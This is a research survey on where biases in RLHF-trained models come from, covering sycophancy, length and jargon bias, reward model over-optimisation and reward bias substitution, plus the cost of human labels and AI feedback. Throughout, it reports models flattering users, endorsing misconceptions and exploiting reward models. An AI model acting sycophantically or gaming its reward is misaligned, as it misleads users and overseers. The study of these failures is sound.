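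## Training experiments that trace a bias to its source

Researchers can trace a bias to its source by changing one of the labels, the underlying language model or the training method while holding the other two fixed, or by measuring the bias after each stage of training. If annotators are the source, their labels should show the bias, the reward model should learn it, and the policy should then shift in the same direction.

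### From annotators' choices to Claude 2

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for each of these steps in Anthropic's data and models. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4 recorded how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. It predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

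All else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but annotators also favoured truthful answers. Training with a weak KL penalty could still turn a preference this small into a strong one.

The effect on real models was less consistent. Claude 2's reward model was trained on human feedback for helpfulness and AI feedback for harmlessness. When Sharma and colleagues used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But the same kind of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The two tests used different prompts and methods, so a reward model's effect on sycophancy evidently depends on how developers use it.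 Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, which Sharma and colleagues attribute partly to pretraining and partly to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

In a further test on 266 misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic answer, which persuasively endorsed the misconception, above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

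Another comparison helps separate the reward model's contribution to sycophancy from the policy's. The researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic and picked the best of 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic when Claude 2's reward model chose, compared with about 25% when an ideal judge always preferred the truth. The policy accounts for the 25%, because it produced no truthful answer in those cases, and the reward model accounts for the other 50 percentage points.

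### Whether annotators prefer agreement when it is wrong

Sharma and colleagues' regression did not separate warranted agreement from flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to assess how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority view of three researchers on 92% of test items.

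The two answers were often equally agreeable. When they differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena votes, close to the 60–40 split in the theoretical example. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, it won only about 52% of the time.

Much of this preference was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by a margin of about 14 percentage points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in Anthropic's data and −2 in Community Alignment. Human judges therefore do not always prefer unwarranted agreement. The datasets differ in their prompts, instructions and annotators, so comparing them does not show which of these matters most.

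### Reward models that exaggerate the labels

A reward model can also acquire a bias that its annotators do not share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to add it, then rewrote the results to remove it. The study compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original answer, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

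Four public reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the features. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. It was only 12.6% for lists, because people liked lists about as much as the reward models, which chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs.

The researchers also correlated the presence of each feature with the choice of answer. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models, so people slightly disliked features that the reward models favoured.

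The training data may explain the reward model's preference for jargon. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, an answer won 54.4% of the time when it alone contained jargon, and 65.5% of the time when it alone contained lists. Jargon may accompany real expertise in ordinary text, but the rewrites added jargon without adding knowledge. Annotators could therefore have chosen the better answer every time and still produced labels that taught a reward model to value jargon for its own sake. The model would then have failed to infer the annotators' reasons, and replacing the annotators would not necessarily fix that.

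To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer and kept the original winner. Further training on these pairs reduced the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. The reward models had favoured these last two features no more than people did, so training against them overcorrected.

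The partial success shows that different data can change the bias, but not that the original labels caused it. Training on examples that penalise jargon would reduce a preference for jargon wherever it came from.

### Length

Removing a suspected cause is a more direct test than training against its effect. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) did this for length with three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD has automatically generated preferences. In all three, the longer answer was preferred slightly more often. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a similarly small difference, with preferred answers averaging 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

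Reward models trained on the three datasets relied on length much more heavily. The correlation between length and score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Singhal and colleagues then balanced the data so that preferred responses were not longer overall than rejected ones. The correlation fell to −0.13 for WebGPT and −0.09 for Stack, which is good evidence that the imbalance had caused it. It was still 0.62 for RLCD, so balancing the data does not always remove the correlation.

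Balancing also reduced the WebGPT reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Either the model had mostly learned to judge by length, or balancing removed other useful information.

On WebGPT, reinforcement learning increased the average answer from 100 tokens to 230, and the longer answers accounted for 98% of the gain in reward. Only 2% of the gain remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. The share that remained was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

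Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting policy 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. Any preference the judges had for long answers cannot fully explain this result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave longer text than the length-based training but won only 48% of comparisons.

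For WebGPT, a slight preference for longer answers in the human labels became a strong one in the reward model and more than doubled the length of the policy's answers. As with the public votes on LMArena, the original preference may partly reflect real differences in quality. Fein and colleagues cite research suggesting that length bias is more than a spurious correlation and that attempts to remove it often overcorrect.

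### Typical text and lost variety

To measure typicality bias, the preference for familiar text, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, assumed that the reward is the sum of an answer's true quality and α times the logarithm of its probability under a pretrained model. A positive α means that people prefer typical text. Substituting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

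new probability ∝ starting probability^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β).

If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so two equally good jokes that the starting policy tells in a ratio of 3 to 1 end up at 9 to 1. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more labels would not remove this effect. But it also reports that some fine-tuned models are more varied than their target, so a loss of variety is not inevitable.

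Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption on 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct. People tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities. However, the typical answers may have been better in other ways, such as clarity. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula applies to whole answers. They support the direction of the effect but cannot be used to calculate its size.

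Other stages of training can remove more variety than preference training does. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the variety of answers from Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a version from each training stage. The version trained to reason step by step, which had imitated two teacher models, lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in preference training. A version trained on broader data lost 38% and 23% in the same stages. Most of the loss occurred before preference training, so annotators' tastes cannot be its main direct cause.

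Models may also still be able to give varied answers after training. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Karouzos and colleagues argue that changes made when a model is used are not enough, but they tested only switching off step-by-step reasoning, which does not rule out a benefit from different prompts.

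### The same labels on different base models

The strongest evidence that annotators don't cause every bias in a reward model comes from training different base models on identical labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Brian Christian and colleagues examined ten leading public reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. They used a method that scores every token in a model's vocabulary as a reply to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had used this method to compare two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom", and the one built on Gemma to variants of "Love".

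To test whether this was part of a wider pattern, Christian and colleagues used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", or with communion, such as "family" and "friendship". They asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, a little below the conventional threshold for a medium effect.

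These ten models differed in more than their base model, so the researchers also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same labels and training settings for both. With about 77,000 preference labels from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two reward models narrowed until about a third of the way through training, but a clear difference remained.

The next experiment varied the amount of data, using 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 labels from another collection. More labels narrowed the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models, which largely closed at around 100,000. However, reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 labels. Public Llama and Gemma reward models also differed from each other, even though they were trained on more than 630,000 labels. Their developer had used a method designed to preserve features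 of the underlying language model, which may explain why the difference lasted.

The labels cannot explain a difference between two reward models trained on the same labels. The starting models had already been trained to follow instructions, which could have introduced developers' preferences. But Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma. Pretraining can therefore influence a finished chatbot in two ways: through the starting policy and through the reward model.

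A preference inherited from the base model can gradually fade as labels accumulate, unlike a bias that annotators share. How quickly it fades probably depends on what the labels cover. Most preference datasets probably contain few one-word answers about the greatest thing in the world, so the scores for such answers may depend heavily on the base model.

The experiment measures differences between reward models but does not show which one was closer to what the annotators wanted. Most of the tests used single words, and the researchers did not train policies against their reward models, so the size of the effect on a chatbot's ordinary answers is unknown.

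### Sycophancy before preference training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in the policies themselves, testing SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 on three benchmarks after each main stage of training. One benchmark measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, another how often it adopted the user's opinions, and the third how often it flattered users when giving personal advice.

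In all nine combinations, the score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase was in Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions, which rose from 72.1% in the base model to 84.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference training. On the same test, OLMo 3's largest increase, 11.7 points, came from a later stage that used verifiable rewards.

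The preference data still favoured sycophancy. Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing with the user, and preferred answers activated it more than rejected ones in all three model families. However, supervised fine-tuning had more opportunity to teach the behaviour, because it used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training.

These results count against preference training as the main source of sycophancy in three fairly small models, but they are weaker evidence about the influence of human annotators. Karouzos and colleagues report that a GPT model judged some of the comparisons in OLMo 3's preference data. Many of the supervised fine-tuning examples also came from more advanced models that had been through preference training. Annotators who labelled data for those models could have influenced the examples indirectly, and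 Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence.

### Repairs that create another bias

A bias can be unsafe to remove even when its source is known. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a public reward model, with a penalty for each token in an answer. They did four training runs at each of two penalty strengths and four with no penalty.

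The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed this drop. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, which shows that the penalty caused both changes.

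Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when suppressing one superficial feature makes the policy rely more on another. A length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers highly. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out a fact, so increased confidence may not explain all of the fall in accuracy.

The usual tests of reward models can miss this problem because they score a fixed set of answers, while training changes which answers the policy gives. In an invented example, a penalty of 0.5 applies only to long answers, β is 0.1, and there are three possible answers, two careful and one overconfident. Policy X starts by giving the two careful answers equally often and never gives the overconfident one. Policy Y starts by giving all three equally often.

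| Answer | Reward, before → after penalty | Policy X's optimum, before → after | Policy Y's optimum, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, careful and correct | 1.0 → 0.5 | 98% → 27% | 87% → 4% |
| Short, overconfident and wrong | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0% → 0% | 12% → 84% |
| Short, careful and correct | 0.6 → 0.6 | 2% → 73% | 2% → 11% |

The repair works for X, which gives shorter answers that are still correct, but fails badly for Y. The reward model is the same in both cases, so any test that scores a fixed set of answers gives the same result.

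Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting policy and give identical results on a fixed set of answers, even for a tester who knows every answer's true quality. The repair succeeds in the first case, improves quality but also shifts a different superficial feature in the second, substitutes a harmful bias in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth. The theorem shows that such tests cannot guarantee success, but not how often they mislead developers in practice.

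The remedy is to compare answers from policies optimised with and without the repair, measuring their true quality and any change in superficial features that the repair did not target. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are enough to distinguish the four outcomes. They recommend testing at least two starting policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. Full training is not always necessary, since testers can use the reward model to pick the best of several answers. But they still need a reliable measure of quality, which is easy to get for factual questions with known answers and much harder for tact or style. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose would also need this kind of test.

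Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias and found that none reported all the evidence needed to establish success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another 12 reported better answers from the optimised policy but did not adequately track other features. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the policy's true quality. Most of these methods are therefore unproven, but they have not been shown to fail.

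One of the retested methods adjusts scores to remove their correlation with length. Pooled across all prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy's answers compete with other answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the adjusted scores still depended on length. On a test of general instructions, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer ones, and using one of them to select answers reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The other retested method, from Fein and colleagues, did better and still improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models.

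## Measurements of what more human labels buy, and what they cost

People who say human feedback "does not scale" may mean that labels cost too much, that each extra label improves the model less than the one before, or that too few people can judge the work. A bigger budget solves the first problem and makes the second easier to bear. It solves the third only if people with the right expertise can be hired or trained.

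### Budgets from 2020 to 2026

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's annotators spent thousands of hours making 64,832 comparisons of short summaries. If the total was 5,000 hours, each comparison took about 4.6 minutes. Before comparing two summaries, annotators wrote down their interpretation of each without seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

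OpenAI collected comparisons faster for InstructGPT by asking annotators to rank four to nine answers per prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so rankings for 33,000 prompts contain between 198,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These provide less information than the same number of separate labels because comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

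Meta collected many more labels for its 2023 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons and lists the sizes of earlier public datasets, including Anthropic's.

| Project | Preference data | People and time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarisation, 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | 36 contractors thanked by name; thousands of hours |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | About 40 contractors |
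| Anthropic assistant, 2022 | 166,353 comparisons | At one stage, about 20 people had produced 80% of the data |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 1,418,091 comparisons | Weekly batches during several months of work |

The price of a label depends on how long it takes and what the annotator earns. At five minutes each, Meta's comparisons would have taken about 118,000 hours. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruitment company's blog post, puts entry-level pay at $15 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters are advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. A dataset the size of Meta's would cost about $1.8 million at the lower rate and $47 million at the higher one.

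The largest laboratories can afford either. Each major laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on human-generated training data, according to a 2025 Time magazine investigation cited by Lu. The accounts of one supplier, Mercor, make that figure plausible. Mercor hires professionals to produce training data and evaluate models. Citing a financial document obtained by The Information, an American technology outlet, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% came from developers of foundation models, and the company pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or about $410 million in six months.

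These sums cover much more than preference labels. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes Mercor contractors who write example requests, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria, with each task taking several hours. Mercor told the reporter that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If that was also true in the first half of the year, the average contractor earned about $520 a week, equal to 78 minutes at $400 an hour. Either few contractors earn the top advertised rates or most work only a few hours a week.

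Some developers also buy records of what people do, which cost much more than ordinary preference labels. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese data market, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of one user's behaviour and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task.

### Accuracy rises slowly

The falling returns from more labels are easiest to see in the accuracy of reward models, which is how often they pick the answer that annotators preferred in new comparisons. In the summarisation project, OpenAI trained reward models of seven sizes on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the labels added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the model size added about 1.8.

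The gain per doubling is steady, so each additional point requires more labels than the last. Going from 8,000 labels to 64,000 adds about 3.3 points. At the same rate, another five points would take 1.5 million labels in total. The trend could not continue indefinitely, because annotators agreed with each other on only 72% of the training comparisons, and the largest reward models were already approaching the accuracy of a single person.

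Developers can also spend the money on better labels. Using the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with OpenAI's researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover as many comparisons as possible. Their attempts to clean the data generally made the reward model worse. Labels that annotators were unsure about were less useful than confident ones, but including them was better than leaving them out.

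Meta also relied on human annotators, and its reward models were still improving at more than a million comparisons. The helpfulness model's average accuracy was 63.2% on Meta's own test data. This average understates how well the model detects clear differences, because many of the test pairs were nearly equal in quality. The model was right 80.7% of the time when annotators called one answer significantly better, and 54.7% of the time when they saw almost no difference.

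Meta collected new labels each week on answers from its latest model, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it was trained on. Part of a labelling budget therefore goes to keeping the reward model accurate as the policy changes, and many of the 1.4 million labels are for answers that later versions of the model would no longer give.

### How far a policy can push its reward

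*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how real quality changes as a policy is trained harder against a learned reward. Gao and colleagues needed too many labels to collect them from people, so they used a reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human annotators. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and treated its score as the true measure of quality. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised policies against the smaller models.

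They measured the distance a policy had moved as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score R, which starts at zero, followed one formula when they picked the best of n answers and another when they used reinforcement learning:

best of n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d).

Here a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. A larger b means that quality peaks sooner and lower. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

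Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at a²/4b when d = a/2b, and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If, for example, a is 1 and b is 0.2, peak quality is 1.25, reached when the reward model picks from about 1,400 answers. If better labels halved b, peak quality would double to 2.5, but reaching it would take about 200 billion answers. Over-optimisation would still be possible in theory, but no developer would encounter it with this method. It remains a danger in reinforcement learning, which can move a policy much further. Under the reinforcement learning formula, quality returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

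More labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, and above that all of them improved. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same data left it unchanged. The coefficients a and b did not change as regularly with the number of labels as they did with the size of the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for dataset size, so developers can't use their formulas to work out how many labels will be enough.

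The gold model always chose the answer it scored higher, so its labels had no random errors or human bias, and the threshold of 2,000 could be higher with real annotators. OpenAI had already seen the rise and fall with people in its summarisation project, so it is not an artefact of using a model as the labeller. Annotators compared summaries from policies optimised to different degrees. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavy optimisation people liked them less even as the reward model scored them higher. The same kind of curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality.

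### More prompts without more labels

*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports that the gains from RLHF level off quickly. Hou, Du and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on more than 200,000 prompts. Its reward rose throughout, but its scores on mathematics and programming tests improved early and then barely moved. Sampling more answers per prompt helped little after the first few. The table gives average scores on five tests of reasoning and knowledge. The policy averaged 50.7 on these tests before reinforcement learning.

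| Reward model | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for one with 200 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues had also found that larger policies benefit less but do not over-optimise more.

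These results measure the effect of training the policy on more prompts and answers scored by an unchanged reward model, not the value of more human labels. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly found that performance fell when the share of newly collected training prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and suggests that good prompts are scarce. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) cite Hou and colleagues for insignificant gains from much more preference data, although the plateau came from adding prompts.

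Hou and colleagues improved a reward model by giving it more training data. They used 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, and adding questions helped more than adding solutions to the same questions. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so this experiment doesn't measure how much additional human preference labels help either. The researchers suspect that preferences are harder to scale. On a test of general chat, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. They think the larger one may have fitted noise in the labels.

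### Fifteen million votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, avoided the cost of hiring people to judge chatbots by using votes cast by users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, which gave them about 15 million pairs. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs.

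More votes steadily improved all three models' ability to detect planted errors and well-written but irrelevant answers. On questions with a known correct answer, the largest model improved on every test, while the smallest improved on none. No model kept improving on the subjective tests, which used public votes from Chatbot Arena, labels from trained annotators and judgements by GPT-4.

Style explains part of this. Early in training, the reward model agreed with voters about 82% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Further training raised the second figure without lowering the first. More data therefore reduced the exaggerated reliance on length that Singhal and colleagues found in reward models trained on far fewer labels. Chatbot Arena's voters and GPT-4 both favour certain styles, so a reward model that relied less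 on style could predict their choices less accurately. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for style, the largest model did better than the middle one, but more votes still didn't help, and they don't settle why.

More labels may still help models learn subjective preferences. Stack Exchange voters mostly reward good technical answers, so after a few million pairs, more of their votes may add little information about what other people like in a chat. The source of the labels mattered a great deal in an earlier test with 800,000 pairs from each site. Reward models trained on Stack Exchange, Quora and Reddit correctly predicted 62.8%, 60.2% and 55.1% of Chatbot Arena votes, respectively. At the rate of improvement OpenAI measured for summaries, the gap between the best and worst source would equal the gain from seven doublings of the dataset, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

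Wang and colleagues also trained the 72-billion-parameter model on three existing preference datasets, both with and without training it on the forum votes first. The figures are the share of Chatbot Arena votes it predicted correctly, after adjusting for style.

| Preference labels | Without forum votes | With forum votes first |
|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| About 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% |
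| About 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% |

Training on 7,000 labels plus the forum votes worked better than training on 100,000 labels without them. Free votes can therefore replace many paid labels, at least when the paid dataset is small. The three datasets come from different sources, so comparing the rows doesn't isolate the effect of label count.

### Choosing what to label, and when

In theory, choosing informative comparisons and using fresh answers from the current policy can each reduce the number of labels needed. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both ideas on a policy with 9 billion parameters, using 200,000 training prompts with one comparison per prompt.

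The offline version used only labels on answers from the starting policy. The periodic version switched to fresh answers after every 25,600 labels and retrained from scratch. The online version updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. Earlier online methods tended to collapse partway through training, which the team prevented by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for each answer.

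The most efficient version was online and chose which answers to compare. The policy generated 16 answers to each prompt. A set of 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which answer would win in each possible pair, and the system requested a label for the pair on which their predictions varied most. For example, when the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the system compared "positive" with "Neutral" rather than "Positive." with "Positive sentiment.", which would have provided almost no information.

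With fewer than 20,000 labels, this version matched the offline version's performance with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier methods for choosing comparisons cut the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang (2026) steers the policy towards the kinds of answers about which past labels leave the most uncertainty, and also reports needing fewer labels.

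Asghari and colleagues simulated the annotators in their experiment. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made each choice at random, with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry model. The same reward model judged the final policies. The simulation therefore included label noise, but not fatigue, changing standards or departures from the formula that the learner assumed. Real annotators might also do worse on the comparisons this method selects. If the learner's reward model is uncertain about a pair because the answers are subtle, people may find the pair hard too, and their mistakes may be biased in one direction.

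The tenfold saving is also measured against a weak baseline. Meta was already collecting fresh labels every week in 2023, which is closer to the periodic version. A developer who works that way would therefore save less than tenfold by switching.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels collected their way would match a billion collected offline, a saving of 1,000 times. This projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they tested. The fitted curve assumes that the policy's win rate against the starting model keeps approaching 100% as labels accumulate, which rules out a plateau below 100%. The thousandfold saving depends on this assumption, unlike the tenfold saving, which they measured with simulated annotators.

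Online collection can be practical even though each round has to wait for people. Twenty thousand labels in batches of 64 make about 313 rounds. If 64 annotators worked at the same time and each comparison took five minutes, the labelling would take 26 hours in total. The developer would have to keep all 64 available while the models updated between rounds, which is harder to organise than sending out one large batch.

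### When few people can judge the work

Needing fewer labels matters most when each judgement takes an expert a long time. If a lawyer earns $400 for the hour it takes to compare two legal documents, 200,000 comparisons cost $80 million and take 100 years of full-time work, while 20,000 cost $8 million and take ten years. A large laboratory could pay for either and find enough lawyers. But in a field with only 200 specialists, the limit would be the number of specialists rather than the price, because 200,000 hour-long comparisons would require 1,000 hours from each of them.

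There is little direct evidence on how often developers reach that point. High pay is consistent with a shortage, but lawyers and doctors are expensive to hire for any work. Mercor's growth shows that money can still attract many professionals. Some apparent shortages of skill are also shortages of time, as in the reading experiment with the three-minute limit.

Paying for experts does not guarantee good judgements. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese developers have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy by training models with and without it, and have blacklisted some suppliers whose data was a mess. It also relays claims that some suppliers get experts to endorse synthetic data. Careful screening can also miss problems. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that software developers had screened, and a check of 138 of the tasks found substantive problems in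 59.4%.

More labels cannot help with work that no available expert can judge. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as models improve, and suggest that an AI system could explain why one answer is better and a person could check the explanation. Checking an argument is often easier than constructing one, but annotators in earlier experiments were also checking arguments when they approved persuasive wrong answers.

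## Experiments that replace human labels with AI judges, rubrics or automatic checks

Developers can avoid buying most preference labels if a language model or a program produces the reward. A model can compare answers using written principles or score them against a checklist, and a program can check some results. A model can also write critiques that help a person judge. Most of these methods are much cheaper than human labels, but people still have to decide what the principles, checklists and tests reward.

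### Written principles instead of harm labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic without human labels for harmfulness. They wrote a "constitution" of roughly ten principles in ordinary language and had a model apply them in two stages.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. In one example, it told a user how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then asked it to criticise and rewrite its answer using a randomly chosen principle. The model identified the invasion of privacy and rewrote its answer to advise against the idea. After several rounds, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final answers.

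In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers combined this AI feedback with human labels for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and continued as in ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers preferred this assistant to ones trained on human harm labels, but the researchers had told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas annotators in Anthropic's earlier project had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The experiment shows that written principles can correct an unwanted habit without new harm labels, but not that the model judged harm better than annotators with the same instructions would have.

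A list of principles may also miss behaviour that its writers did not foresee. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single general principle can partly replace a long list of specific ones, though both kinds are useful.

### AI and human labels on the same tasks

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one policy on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2, a Google language model, and had people judge the results. PaLM 2 had not been through reinforcement learning, so it had not acquired annotators' preferences that way.

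| Task | Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Preferred to the starting policy | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | Preferred to the starting policy | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | Judged harmless (starting policy: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When people compared the two trained policies, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Yet the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices, with 74.2% accuracy on summaries against 79.3% for the model trained on human labels. A reward model's accuracy therefore doesn't fully predict how good the resulting policy will be.

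Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. At those prices, collecting as many labels as Meta did for Llama 2 would cost about $85,000 with a model and $950,000 with people. The estimate excludes the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI labeller. They also found that training on both kinds of label together was no better than training on human labels alone.

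### Sending only the hard comparisons to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a model for most labels and people for those the model was likely to get wrong. GPT-4o first labelled every pair of answers, and a reward model was trained on those labels. The researchers ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores supported GPT-4o's choice. They kept the labels at the top of the ranking, reversed those at the bottom, and sent people a batch of pairs ranked just above the reversed ones. They then retrained the reward model, counting each human label several times, and repeated the process.

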